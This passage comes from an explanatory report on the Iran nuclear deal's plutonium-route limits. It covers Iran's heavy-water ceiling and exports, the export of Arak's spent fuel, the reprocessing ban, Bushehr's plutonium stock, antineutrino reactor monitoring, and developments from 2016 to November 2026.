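| 8 November 2016 | 130.1 | second excess |
| 19 November 2016 | about 119 | Iran ships out 11 tonnes |
| 14 February 2017 | 124.2 | |
| 17 November 2019 | 131.5 | third excess |

The second excess caused the most trouble, although it was the smallest. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) records that inspectors found the stock at 130.0 tonnes on 25 October. On 2 November the agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, raised his concerns with Salehi. The plant kept running, and by 8 November the stock was over the limit. Iran then said it would prepare 5 tonnes for shipment, and on 12 November it added 6 more. The IAEA's follow-up report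 says that inspectors sealed all 11 tonnes before shipment and checked them again at their destination on 6 December.

Albright and Stricker call this a deliberate breach, because Iran already knew it had reached the limit. The US State Department's spokesman, Mark Toner, stressed that Iran had made no effort to hide it. Both descriptions fit the record. Space Daily's *UN watchdog chides Iran on nuclear deal* reports that Amano told his board such situations "should be avoided in future".

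Iran reported the 2019 excess itself, and inspectors confirmed it the next day, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2019). By then the United States had left the deal and Iran was breaching it in response. Even so, extra heavy water posed little immediate danger. That spring, the Arms Control Association's *Iran Announces Countermoves on Nuclear Deal* (2019) had noted that the Arak reactor was probably years from operation and that Iran could not reprocess its spent fuel.

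### A ceiling or an estimate

Iran denied that it had broken the limit. Its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, argued that 130 tonnes was "only an estimate", so a further 1 or 2 percent was permissible, according to the Financial Tribune, an Iranian newspaper. All three excesses would fall within that margin, since the largest was 1.2 percent. The annex's wording gives him some support. It holds Iran to "no more than" 5,060 centrifuges, but says only that Iran's heavy-water needs "are estimated to be" 130 tonnes. Ynetnews' *US, Iran clash over heavy water limits* also contrasted the heavy-water wording with the deal's stricter limits on enriched uranium.

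Iran's atomic energy organisation had claimed that Iran met its duty by putting the excess heavy water on the market. Najafi went further in March 2017, telling the IAEA's board that nothing obliged Iran to ship out heavy water above 130 tonnes if it had no buyer, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Provides More Detail on Iran* (2017).

The United States treated 130 tonnes as a ceiling. In a November 2016 statement to the board, reproduced by Iran Watch, it said that offering heavy water for sale did not by itself meet Iran's commitment. It replied to Najafi by citing a different part of the deal. Davenport reports in *IAEA Board Meets, Discusses Iran* that the American delegate said that the deal bars Iran from accumulating heavy water for 15 years and that any excess cannot remain in the country.

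The best evidence for a ceiling is a decision that Iran helped make. On 14 January 2016, two days before the deal took effect, the Joint Commission (2016) approved Iran's plan for its surplus and required it to send abroad "any heavy water in excess of 130 metric tonnes". The Commission described the decision as a common understanding of what the commitments cover. Strictly, the instruction applied only to the days before the deal took effect, so Iran could argue that it did not settle what applied afterwards. But it is hard to see why the parties would insist on 130 tonnes in January and accept 132 in February. The decision also required Iran to move the excess abroad before finding buyers, which Najafi said Iran was not obliged to do.

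His argument about buyers also has a practical flaw. If Iran had to export heavy water only when it had a buyer, the limit would lapse whenever the market was full, as it was in 2016.

None of the excesses was large enough to matter for a hidden reactor, since even 1.5 tonnes is less than 3 percent of what the new core at Arak needs. The other parties were worried because Iran was choosing its own margin of error and might then try to do the same with the uranium limits.

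### Unsold water in Oman

The other dispute concerned heavy water that Iran had sent abroad but still owned. Albright and Stricker argued that it should count towards the 130-tonne limit. By that count, Iran was far over the limit in May 2016, with 116.7 tonnes at home and 70 in Oman. *Analysis of the IAEA’s Fifth Iran Nuclear Deal Report* (Albright and Stricker, 2017) put the total at 135.2 tonnes in February 2017, which was still over the limit. The deal's annex gives some support to their argument, because it refers to delivering the excess to an international buyer, and Oman was only storing it. *U.N. Nuclear Watchdog Confirms Iran Shipped Sensitive Material Abroad* (Murphey, 2016) reports that the United States and its allies also insisted that Oman could not be the final destination.

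The Joint Commission's decision contradicts their view by letting the excess stay outside Iran, subject to IAEA verification, "in anticipation of the expeditious sale and delivery to international buyers". Albright and Stricker first criticized the arrangement when the decision was still secret, and they kept that view after the Commission began publishing its decisions.

The purpose of the limit also favours counting only the water inside Iran, since water in Oman cannot moderate a reactor in Iran. Iran would have needed the Joint Commission's approval to bring the water back, under a rule that covered transfers of such goods to Iran wherever they came from. Albright and Stricker quote this rule to argue that sales from Oman to other countries needed approval too.

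However, the effectiveness of storage abroad depended on how well it was monitored. Albright and Stricker report that inspectors were not monitoring the water in Oman in person until November 2016. The IAEA's May 2016 report records that the agency verified the quantity of the February shipment on 21 April, but does not give the location. Some sales were also slow. Salehi claimed in November that a buyer was ready for the 11 tonnes, according to Space Daily's *Iran says 11 tonnes of heavy water sent to Oman*, but the Arms Control Association still described them as in storage the following spring. Stricker (2019) was still urging Washington to press the IAEA for an account of any water that remained in Oman.

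### Did buying the excess reward Iran?

The United States was the first buyer, agreeing on 22 April 2016 to pay $8.6 million for 32 tonnes, or about $270 a kilogram, through its Department of Energy. ExchangeMonitor's *Iranian Heavy Water Arrives in U.S* (2016) reports that by early September the water had reached Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which was distributing it to users. Russia bought most or all of the remaining 38 or so tonnes of the first 70. It paid in natural uranium, and in February 2017 inspectors verified the arrival of 125.4 tonnes. Iran had in effect traded a material used in the plutonium route for raw material used in the uranium route, although the limits on centrifuges and enriched uranium restricted what it could do with the natural uranium.

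Republican leaders in Congress objected to the American purchase. Ed Royce, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, warned that it would encourage Iran to make more heavy water to sell, and Speaker Paul Ryan called it a direct subsidy to Iran's nuclear programme. Albright and Stricker feared that the purchase would make Iran look like a legitimate nuclear supplier (*U.S. Purchase of Iran’s Heavy Water*, 2016). Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz practically confirmed that fear when he presented the purchase as a message to the world that Iran's heavy water was fit to buy.

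The administration replied that the purchase put the water to harmless use. It also argued that letting the water reach the open market would create a serious proliferation risk, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Hubbub Over Iran's Heavy Water*. But the 32 tonnes were already in Oman, so buying them didn't remove any heavy water from Iran. At most, the purchase kept the export arrangement working by showing that water sent abroad could be sold.

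The charge that the purchase was a subsidy is also weaker than it sounds. Albright and Stricker calculate that Iran sold the water for less than it cost to make, though diluting it would have earned Iran nothing. The purchase also didn't create the extra capacity, which they say came from equipment Iran had bought earlier. In December 2016 Iran announced that it would export only about 20 tonnes a year because the market was oversupplied, according to Fox News' *Iran will reduce its heavy water exports* (2016). Moniz had by then promised "a first purchase only", as Press TV's *US finalizing deal to buy Iran heavy water* (2016) reports.

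The critics have a stronger case when they argue that Iran had an alternative to selling its excess. Stephen Mull, the State Department's coordinator for the deal, testified that Iran had to dispose of the excess by selling it abroad. The Institute for Science and International Security's *State Department’s Questionable Testimony on U.S. Heavy Water Purchase* counters that Iran could have blended it down to ordinary water. That would have been cheap and safe, and would have spared the United States a purchase it hardly needed. The Oak Ridge facility wanted only 6 tonnes, and Albright and Stricker report that it cancelled a Canadian company's contract so that it could get them from Iran.

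Diluting Iran's surplus heavy water would have protected against a hidden reactor at least as well as exporting it. The annex mentions only export, however, so the other parties could press Iran to dilute the surplus but could not cite a clause requiring it. Because the plant's output was not limited either, they would have had to find a buyer or renew the argument every few months.

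## Sending spent fuel abroad and banning reprocessing

The rebuilt reactor at Arak would still have made some plutonium, and an operator that kept the spent fuel would eventually have enough for a weapon. The plutonium cannot be used in a weapon until reprocessing separates it from the fuel. Under the JCPOA's remaining two measures, Iran agreed to send Arak's spent fuel abroad and not to reprocess spent fuel from any reactor.

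Hickey calls exporting the spent fuel the critical provision, because a state that can accumulate spent fuel keeps the option of building a weapon. The reprocessing ban covers fuel that has not yet left the country, including fuel from the Bushehr power station.

### Arak's spent fuel

Paragraph 11 of the annex published by the EEAS requires Iran to ship out all spent fuel from the rebuilt reactor for as long as the reactor lasts. This applies to fuel "regardless of its origin", so it includes reloads that Iran makes itself. Each load must leave within one year of unloading, or whenever the receiving country considers it safe to move.

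The second half of that deadline leaves room for long delays. Spent fuel from power reactors normally cools for five years before it travels, according to Ahmad and colleagues, though a shipper can move it sooner by putting less in each cask. At Arak, even a five-year wait would have been tolerable. If the reactor had used one load of fuel a year, the pool would have held about 5.5 kg of plutonium after five years and the core up to 1.1 kg more, still less than the 8 kg that counts as a significant quantity. Iran could have built up 8 kg in that time only by running the reactor almost without a break. With the one-year deadline, the whole site would have held little more than 2 kg.

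The shipments would also have been small. A core load at Arak contains about 0.3 tonnes of uranium, while Bushehr discharges about 27 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Ahmad and colleagues had suggested adding Arak's fuel to the shipments Russia had already agreed to take from Bushehr.

### What Iran could still do with irradiated material

For 15 years from January 2016, Iran was not to reprocess spent fuel, do research on reprocessing, or acquire a plant that could separate plutonium, uranium or neptunium. But its hospitals needed isotopes that are made by chemically processing irradiated material. Producers make molybdenum-99, for example, by irradiating small uranium targets and extracting the isotope in hot cells. The annex therefore allows Iran to process irradiated targets for medical and industrial isotopes, but only if they contain enriched uranium, because natural uranium targets would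 yield more plutonium.

Paragraph 20 also forbids plants that can extract plutonium from "fertile targets", meaning material that neutrons can turn into fissile material. If Iran had put natural uranium in the new reactor's irradiation channels, it would still have needed such a plant to extract the plutonium. Even Iran's small, hidden experiments of 1988 to 1992 would have broken the research ban.

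Hot cells are harder to regulate, since the same shielded room can be used to produce isotopes or to reprocess spent fuel. Without the Joint Commission's approval, Iran could have only cells smaller than 6 cubic metres, roughly a cube 1.8 m on each side. Connected cells counted as one, so Iran could not join several small cells into a large one. The cells had to be next to the Arak reactor, the Tehran reactor or an isotope production centre. Iran also had to buy their equipment through the deal's procurement channel. An attempt to buy manipulators or leaded windows elsewhere, like those the press reported in 2003, would have been a breach even if Iran had not yet built anything.

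Plutonium can be separated in a small cell, but the cell's size limits how much fuel anyone can process at a time. Iran would have needed to process more than 2 tonnes of uranium from the rebuilt reactor to obtain 8 kg of plutonium.

Iran also wanted to examine its fuel after irradiation to see how it had performed. Destructive examination, which means cutting the fuel open, would happen in the partners' laboratories abroad, with Iranian specialists taking part. Iran could carry out non-destructive examination at Arak, in cells with no physical connection to those for isotopes.

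Finally, Iran was not to "produce, seek, or acquire" separated plutonium, which also ruled out buying it. The same ban covered highly enriched uranium and the less common uranium-233 and neptunium-237. Iran was also not to make, cast or machine plutonium or uranium metal, work normally needed to produce a bomb's core.

| Commitment | Paragraph | Duration | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send Arak's spent fuel abroad | 11 | lifetime of the reactor | firm: the fuel "will be shipped out" |
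| Send abroad the spent fuel of all other reactors | 17 | no end date | weak: Iran "intends to" |
| No reprocessing of spent fuel and no research on it | 18, 19 | 15 years | firm; afterwards Iran "does not intend to" |
| No plants that can separate plutonium, uranium or neptunium | 20 | 15 years | firm; afterwards Iran "does not intend to" |
| Hot cells smaller than 6 cubic metres | 21 | 15 years | firm, unless the Joint Commission approves a larger one |
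| New examinations of irradiated fuel in Iran only at Arak and only non-destructive | 22, 23 | 15 years | firm |
| No plutonium or uranium metal | 24, 26 | 15 years | firm; after year 10 the Joint Commission may allow research on uranium metal fuel for the Tehran reactor |
| No separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 25 | 15 years | firm |

### The plutonium at Bushehr

Bushehr's reactor produces about 3,000 MW of heat, 150 times the limit for the rebuilt reactor at Arak. Bernstein, Bowden and colleagues (2020) write in *Colloquium*, a review of neutrino detection for nuclear security, that a reactor of that size normally produces 100 to 200 kg of plutonium a year. Sokolski, who heads the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, a think tank in Virginia, estimates in *Missing from US-Iran talks* (2026) that the 210 tons of spent fuel in the plant's storage pool contain more than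 2,000 kg of plutonium, enough for over 200 weapons.

*Iran's Nuclear Dust Clouds US Radioactive Diplomacy*, from Rasanah, a Saudi institute that studies Iran, gives the calculation behind this figure and attributes it to the IAEA. The calculation multiplies the heat the plant has produced by an average of 0.25 g of plutonium per megawatt-day. At that rate, 2,000 kg corresponds to a little over seven years at full power. That is plausible for a plant that entered commercial operation in 2013, and it fits the range Bernstein and colleagues give.

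The arrangement for this fuel predates the JCPOA. Kucia reports in *Russia, Iran Finalize Spent Fuel Agreement* that Russia agreed in 1995 to complete the plant and supply its fuel, and that it promised the United States to take the spent fuel back. Iran and Russia did not sign a contract until February 2005. It covers ten years of fuel and obliges Iran to return the fuel after use, according to the Arms Control Association. RIA Novosti (2005) reported that a vice-president of Iran's atomic energy organisation said the deadlines for returning the fuel had been the main obstacle. President Putin had just promised President Bush that Russia would stop helping Iran if the fuel did not come back.

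Despite the contract, 210 tons of spent fuel have built up, nearly eight years' worth at 27 tonnes a year. At least 70 tons must therefore have been in the pool for longer than the usual five years of cooling. TASS's *Returning spent nuclear fuel to Russia from Iran envisaged in agreements* traces Iran's duty to return the fuel to supplements to a 1992 agreement, so a missing legal basis is unlikely to explain the long storage.

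The stock will probably keep growing. The head of the Russian nuclear company Rosatom said in September 2026 that 80 of its specialists were again working on the plant's second and third units, and that six more had arrived for scheduled maintenance of the first (*Лихачев*, 2026, in the Russian government's newspaper Российская газета).

Most of this plutonium is well below weapon grade, but Bushehr's operators once removed fuel early. In 2012 they unloaded the core after only two months of irradiation, apparently because metal fragments had got into the cooling water, then reloaded it and restarted the reactor that December. The IAEA was apparently not fully informed, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Iran*, and the episode worried other governments. Lightly irradiated fuel can end up in the pool without any cheating, so regular inspection matters more at Bushehr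 than the normal quality of its plutonium suggests.

Sokolski doubts that the inspections were ever frequent enough. Fox News' *Experts warn Trump administration any Iran deal must close plutonium pathway* quotes him saying that inspectors last visited Bushehr on 27 August 2025. Even before that they came only every 90 days, which he considers more than enough time to divert fuel and perhaps turn it into weapons. Karimi's *Beyond alarmism* (2026) replied that plutonium in spent fuel under IAEA safeguards does not give Iran the practical ability to make a bomb. According to ExchangeMonitor's *Iran nuclear plant debate revives calls for tighter spent fuel safeguards* (2026), Sokolski answered in July that the concern remained unresolved after attacks on the plant.

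They disagree mainly about whether Iran could separate the plutonium in time. Sokolski's 90 days match the upper end of the IAEA's estimate for producing a first weapon's worth, but that estimate assumes the state already has a working reprocessing plant. There was no public evidence of one in Iran when Hickey wrote in 2021. Without a plant, even a large amount of plutonium in the pool is not a short-notice threat. Karimi's argument depends on safeguards, though, so it is weaker if inspectors have stayed away for months.

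According to Rasanah, Sokolski wants near-real-time surveillance at Bushehr and shipments of spent fuel to Russia or another responsible country every 36 months. More frequent shipments would help less there than at Arak, where export would have kept the stock below what a single weapon needs. Bushehr makes 300 to 600 kg of plutonium in 36 months, enough for dozens of weapons. Export would reduce the stock but still leave a large one, so the ban on reprocessing matters more.

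### Getting past every measure

To make a weapon from Arak's fuel, Iran would have had to run the rebuilt reactor for years, hold back spent fuel it had agreed to send abroad, build a hidden plant to separate the plutonium, and shape the metal. Inspectors or foreign intelligence agencies might have noticed any of these steps.

Suppose, for illustration, that other states had a 50% chance of detecting each of three things: the missing fuel, the plant, and the metal work. If those chances were independent, a violator would have a one in eight chance of hiding all three. Even a mediocre safeguard therefore adds a good deal of protection if a violator has to get past it as well as the others.

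Some violations would have been much easier to detect than others. Missing fuel is the easiest to notice because inspectors know where it should be and how many assemblies there are, whereas a hidden separation plant could be anywhere. The Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA wider access, permits environmental sampling away from declared sites. According to Bernstein and colleagues, however, the agency has not approved such sampling for routine use and usually reserves it for cases where it has a specific concern. But a separation plant needs irradiated material, so accounting for all the fuel also limits what an undiscovered plant could produce.

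The chances are also not really independent, because a government that expels the inspectors gets rid of most of the monitoring at once. In 2005, critics of the Bushehr contract feared that Iran would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, break its agreement with Russia and process the fuel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russia, Iran Sign Pacts on Nuclear Plant*. In March 2026, Iranian politicians were openly calling for Iran to leave the treaty, according to the Stimson Center's *Nuclear Security News and Member Updates Roundup, March 2026* (2026). Export holds up best in that situation, because Iran cannot reach fuel that has already left the country. A state that has kept to the reprocessing ban would also have to build a plant before it could process any fuel, which would give other governments time to respond.

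### Monitoring a reactor by its antineutrinos

Inspectors have no simple way to measure the plutonium in spent fuel, because radiation from the fission products masks the plutonium's signal. They count assemblies, seal containers, film the pool, and look for the glow that strongly radioactive fuel produces under water. Bernstein and colleagues explain that the glow confirms little more than that the fuel is present and sufficiently radioactive. The IAEA therefore relies on an unbroken record of where the fuel has been. If that record has a gap, inspectors might find the reactor closed and running but be unable to tell whether somebody had replaced the fuel during the gap.

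Christensen and colleagues examined this situation in their 2014 simulation of the original reactor. In their scenario, based on North Korea's obstruction of inspectors in the early 1990s, the reactor shuts down after 270 days with 8 kg of plutonium in its core, and the inspectors lose access. When they return, the reactor is running again, and they have to find out whether the 8 kg is still inside.

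The proposed detector would weigh 10 to 15 tonnes and stand outside the building, 17.5 m from the centre of the core. Plutonium-239 fissions give off fewer detectable antineutrinos than uranium-235 fissions, with lower energies on average, so a core that has run for nine months has a different antineutrino spectrum from a fresh one. In simulations, the detector could pick up a full refuelling within about 7 days and, with 90 days of data, a partial refuelling that removed as little as 1.9 kg of plutonium, both at 90 percent confidence.

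The method can also work if the reactor stays shut down, because a few long-lived fission products keep emitting antineutrinos. If measurement began within a month of shutdown, the detector could confirm within 30 days that the irradiated core was still in place. But the signal is much weaker than a running reactor's, and cosmic rays produce similar events. The team assumed that a detector above ground could filter out enough of these events while the reactor was running.

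These figures do not apply directly to the rebuilt reactor. Its whole core would contain less plutonium than the 1.9 kg whose removal could be detected at the original. Failing to detect the removal of a single load would matter less, though, because one load contains far too little plutonium for a weapon.

Antineutrino detectors have improved since 2014. Some had already monitored reactors from below ground, including one that ran from 2003 to 2008 at the San Onofre power station in California, but working at the surface was harder. Bernstein and colleagues report that PROSPECT, a 4-ton detector at a research reactor, was the first to work at the surface with a signal about as strong as the background. Another group took an 80 kg prototype on a trailer to a power reactor and detected antineutrinos with no shielding overhead.

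In March 2020 the review described the technology as ready for a first practical use close to a reactor. It repeated the 7-day result for a 5-ton detector, which is probably the idealised version that misses no events, while the original study's 10 to 15 tonnes allow for realistic losses. It identified an agreement between particular states that lack a long record of inspections and trust as the likely first use, because cost would matter less there than in the IAEA's routine work. Iran's situation fits that description well, but the detectors were still experimental and not part of ordinary safeguards.

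### Weak points in the wording

Plutonium below weapon grade can still fuel a weapon, and Christensen and colleagues note that states have already made nuclear explosives from it. This is a serious objection to relying on the quality of Arak's plutonium, but it has little force against the export duty or the reprocessing ban, because Iran had to send all of Arak's spent fuel abroad and could not separate plutonium of any grade for 15 years. The IAEA's 8 kg figure also refers to total plutonium, unless nearly all of it is the isotope plutonium-238.

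The annex sends Arak's spent fuel to a "mutually determined location" rather than a named country, and leaves the details to later contracts. Iran's trouble selling its heavy water shows how such an arrangement can stall, and most countries are even more reluctant to accept spent fuel. Hickey considered Russia the likely destination, though he noted that it already had serious problems with its own nuclear waste. He argued that sending the fuel to a country with nuclear weapons would add no proliferation risk, since both Russia and the United States have far more plutonium than their weapons programmes need. The annex has no fallback if nobody accepts the fuel. Arak's small output makes this less urgent, because at one load a year the other parties would have had several years to find a recipient before the pool held enough plutonium for a weapon.

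A bigger problem is that paragraph 17 says only that Iran "intends" to ship out all its spent fuel. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2016) overstates this commitment when it lists the export of spent fuel from Iran's reactors among the things Iran "must" do. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iran Deal*, a section-by-section analysis, raises the question of whether the commitment includes fuel from Bushehr and the Tehran reactor. It does, because the annex covers "all future and present" power and research reactors.

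Iran's contract with Russia makes up for much of this weakness at Bushehr, at least on paper. The Tehran reactor is small and runs on fuel with little uranium-238, so its plutonium is a minor concern. The weakness would have been greatest for a future reactor that Iran built and fuelled itself, because no foreign supplier could have demanded the spent fuel back. The deal barred Iran from building another heavy-water reactor for 15 years, but it did not forbid a light-water one.

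The reprocessing ban would have expired in January 2031. The Bipartisan Policy Center concluded that Iran could presumably reprocess after that, which is the natural reading of the text. A statement that Iran "does not intend to" reprocess is not a promise, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows reprocessing plants that the IAEA inspects. With such a plant, Iran would have been one to three months from its first weapon's worth of plutonium, by the IAEA's assumption, even if it had obeyed every rule until then.

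The permanent duty to export Arak's spent fuel is a good safeguard against reprocessing after the ban ended in 2031, because a reprocessing plant would have had almost no fuel from that reactor. Political pressure could also have continued after the ban. Hickey lists Argentina, Brazil, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan as having considered reprocessing plants and then dropped the idea because of the international reaction. Neither safeguard is enough for Bushehr, because its spent fuel pool would have held tonnes of plutonium when the ban ended, and the deal included only an intention to export that fuel. Sokolski (2026), in *Something to talk about*, wants a new agreement in which Iran promises not to reprocess any spent fuel. Schiff (2026), in *Addressing Iran's Plutonium Pathway*, likewise argues that a durable deal has to close the plutonium route as well as limit enrichment.

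The ban ended before 2031. UN sanctions returned in September 2025, and in October Iran, Russia and China declared that they considered the JCPOA terminated, according to *Nuclear program of Iran*. The Russian contract for Bushehr's fuel is separate from the JCPOA. In May 2026, The Moscow Times' *Another Russia-linked nuclear power plant is at risk from war* still described Russia as committed to taking the fuel back.

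## What happened to these limits from 2016 to 2026

Iran had to disable the old Arak reactor before it received any sanctions relief. According to NTI, the IAEA confirmed on 16 January 2016 that Iran had removed the reactor vessel, called the calandria, and made it "inoperable" with concrete.

Iran dealt with its surplus centrifuges less drastically. By Chin and Lincy's count, it removed about 10,000 first-generation machines and 1,000 of more advanced types from the halls at Natanz, and about 2,000 from its underground plant at Fordow. The deal did not require Iran to destroy the machines. Iran stored them all at Natanz, where the IAEA monitored them.

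### The redesign project and the American withdrawal

China and the United States led the Working Group of foreign partners that was to help rebuild the reactor, and China supplied much of the engineering. In April 2017 the China National Nuclear Corporation signed a contract with Iran's atomic energy organisation to work and advise on the preliminary design. According to NTI, this settled doubts about whether Iran would use only its own companies.

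On 8 May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States was leaving the deal. Britain took the American place at the head of the Working Group. The project continued, but it depended on foreign companies that needed protection from American sanctions. The United States kept issuing sanctions waivers for work at Arak until it ended them in May 2020. The Biden administration restored them in February 2022.

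For almost two years, any foreign company that worked on the reactor risked American penalties. Because Iran relied on foreign partners, the United States could hold up one of the most useful parts of a deal it had left. It is hard to say how much delay this caused, since the project had been moving slowly before 2020 and didn't speed up noticeably after 2022.

### Iran's law of 2020 and the loss of monitoring

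Iran took no action at Arak in response to the American withdrawal from the deal. It kept to most of its nuclear commitments for another year, and the IAEA monitored them under the deal's full terms until 8 May 2019. Iran then abandoned the commitments step by step and stopped implementing them altogether on 23 February 2021.

In December 2020 Iran's parliament passed a law meant to press the United States into lifting sanctions. It called for a return to the original Arak design, enrichment to 20 percent, and an end to the extra inspections if sanctions stayed in place. The government began enriching to 20 percent in January 2021 and cut back inspections in February, but it did not carry out the clause on Arak, the plutonium route.

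The inspectors lost access in stages. Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty still covered the reactor, which they last visited on 14 May 2025. They also visited three declared sites with hot cells or laboratories that month. But the safeguards agreement does not cover the heavy-water production plant, because the plant handles no nuclear material. Inspectors had access to it only under the deal and the Additional Protocol, and Iran stopped applying both in February 2021.

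In June 2022 Iran removed the remaining surveillance equipment that the IAEA used to monitor the deal. The agency said it had lost "continuity of knowledge" about Iran's heavy water and could not restore it. Even if inspectors measured every tank today, they could not tell how much Iran had made in the meantime or whether some had gone elsewhere. At its nominal capacity of 16 tonnes a year, the heavy water plant could have made about 70 tonnes between February 2021 and June 2025, roughly enough to fill the redesigned reactor. At the faster rate of 2016 it could have made about 110 tonnes. By 2025 nobody outside Iran could check whether it was keeping to the old limit. A hidden second reactor was still unlikely, because Iran would have had to build, fuel and cool it without anyone noticing.

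The known reactor hardly changed. According to *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2024), inspectors on 23 October 2024 saw no significant change since their previous report. Iran did not plan to start commissioning the reactor before 2025 and expected to operate it in 2026. The reactor also had two new names, the Khondab Heavy Water Research Reactor and the IR-20. The name "IR-20" matches the redesign's limit of 20 MWth, as "IR-40" had matched the original 40 MWth.

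### The strikes of 2025 and the return of UN sanctions

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. Most of the targets were part of the uranium programme, but Israel also hit the Arak reactor and the heavy-water plant next to it. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the reactor was still under construction and contained no nuclear material. The strike on it therefore carried little risk of contamination.

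The heavy-water plant ran until the attack. The IAEA judged from satellite images that the strikes had damaged key buildings and that the plant had not operated since. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom then used the deal's procedure for restoring UN sanctions. The sanctions returned on 28 September, 30 days after the three countries' request, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. President Masoud Pezeshkian said Iran would stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Iran announced that it would suspend an arrangement for new inspections it had reached with the IAEA in Cairo on 9 September. Iran formally ended that arrangement on 20 November, the day the agency's board asked for regular reports on Iran's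 uranium.

The UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) notes that the six restored Security Council resolutions require Iran to suspend enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water projects. On paper, this is much stricter than the JCPOA, which had allowed Iran to finish a redesigned heavy-water reactor with foreign help. The resolutions require Iran to stop building the reactor and making heavy water, and they offer it no equivalent of the Chinese design contract. Iran disputes that the resolutions are back in force. Inspectors lost the ability to monitor the plutonium route around the time these limits tightened, and the IAEA has not been able to verify whether Iran is complying.

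### The strike of March 2026

American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026. Two days after the second round, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) says that Iran reported an attack on the heavy-water plant on 27 March, and that satellite images showed severe damage on 29 March. Some accounts date the strike to 29 March.

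Press reports have also confused the heavy water plant with the reactor, which is easy to do because both are at the same complex and both are called Arak or Khondab. The Oman Observer's *IAEA says heavy water plant 'damaged' after strike* reported the agency's statement that a facility was "no longer operational". The agency meant the plant, since the reactor had never operated.

| | Reactor | Heavy-water production plant |
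|---|---|---|
| Purpose | research and isotopes; makes plutonium as it runs | makes the heavy water the reactor needs |
| Operation | never ran and never held nuclear material | ran until June 2025 |
| Status under safeguards | a nuclear facility | not a nuclear facility |
| Last IAEA verification on site | 14 May 2025 | February 2021 |
| Strikes of June 2025 | hit while under construction | key buildings damaged, production stopped |
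| Strikes of 2026 | no new hit in the IAEA's June report | severe damage, attack reported on 27 March |

Even for the plant, "no longer operational" is ambiguous, because the IAEA had already said in September 2025 that the plant had not run since the June strikes. It is unclear from the two statements whether Iran had repaired the plant during the winter or the agency meant that the new damage ruled out an early restart.

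The war also reached the one site in Iran that holds a large amount of plutonium. Iran told the IAEA about attacks in March and April on the grounds of the Bushehr power station, and satellite images showed damage to a structure about 350 m from the reactor. The reactor had been running for years and had tonnes of spent fuel in its pool, so a direct hit could have released radioactive material on a scale that was never possible at Arak.

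### The position in November 2026

On 17 June 2026, Trump and Pezeshkian signed a memorandum on the terms of a final agreement. Iran would deal with its enriched uranium, for instance by diluting it on site under IAEA supervision. This comes from the agency's report of 13 November, which the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026) published in condensed form in Persian. According to Ynet's *Satellite images show Iran rebuilding suspected nuclear weapons site*, Iran also agreed not to advance its nuclear programme for 60 days. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July.

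According to the same Ynet article, analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security saw in satellite images that crews were repairing Taleghan 2, a suspected weapons research building near Tehran, and that traffic continued at the tunnels known as Pickaxe Mountain. The analysts saw nothing unusual at Natanz, Isfahan or Fordow. Neither of the two sites causing concern was part of the plutonium route.

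In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. In November the agency reported that its inspectors had still seen no declared site except Bushehr, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency therefore could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use, though this does not mean it had evidence of diversion.

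The IAEA's most specific worry was a new uranium enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran had declared on 12 June 2025, the day before the first strikes. Inspectors had planned to visit it the next day and still did not know exactly where it was, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

The agency had reported in June that it could no longer check for plutonium reprocessing at three places: the Tehran reactor, a hot-cell complex that extracts medical isotopes, and the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratories, where Iran had once separated small amounts of plutonium. These sites matter because of their equipment and skilled staff, but they could not quickly process the tonnes of fuel a weapon would require, and Arak had produced none.

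Inspectors' access to Bushehr had improved. Sokolski had complained that they last came in August 2025, but the IAEA inspected the plant again on 1–3 June 2026 and returned in September and October. According to Tabnak, in October it also prepared to verify spent fuel that Iran expects to move from the pool to a new dry storage facility in 2027. The plan suggests that some of the fuel Russia has promised to take back will stay in Iran for years.

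Meanwhile, diplomats were discussing uranium. In late October the broadcaster Al Arabiya published the main points of a draft framework, summarised in Business Standard's *US-Iran draft proposes uranium transfer, reopening Hormuz within 7 days*. Iran would send its highly enriched uranium to another country or dilute it, and an independent body would verify each phase before the next began. In November, Sputnik's *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026) relayed another Al Arabiya report of a plan to limit enrichment to 3.67 percent and bring inspectors back under a mandate still to be agreed. Neither account mentions a plutonium measure. Both rely on unnamed sources at a single broadcaster, so they are weak evidence of what a final text might contain.

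Leaving plutonium out of a preliminary deal would be understandable, because inspectors had lost track of a large stock of highly enriched uranium, while the Arak reactor was damaged and had no fuel. Leaving it out of a final agreement would be riskier. If that agreement replaced the UN resolutions and covered only uranium, Iran would no longer face any special ban on heavy-water reactors or reprocessing, and nothing would take the place of the four measures of 2015.

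### How far Iran reopened each route

By June 2025, just before the strikes, Iran had gone far past the JCPOA's uranium limits. The table compares the two routes, using the IAEA's figures for 2025 except for the breakout time, which Albright and colleagues estimated in November 2024.

| | Under the deal | Before the strikes of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges | 5,060 enriching uranium at Natanz | over 20,000 installed at three plants, not all in use |
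| Highest enrichment | 3.67% | 60% |
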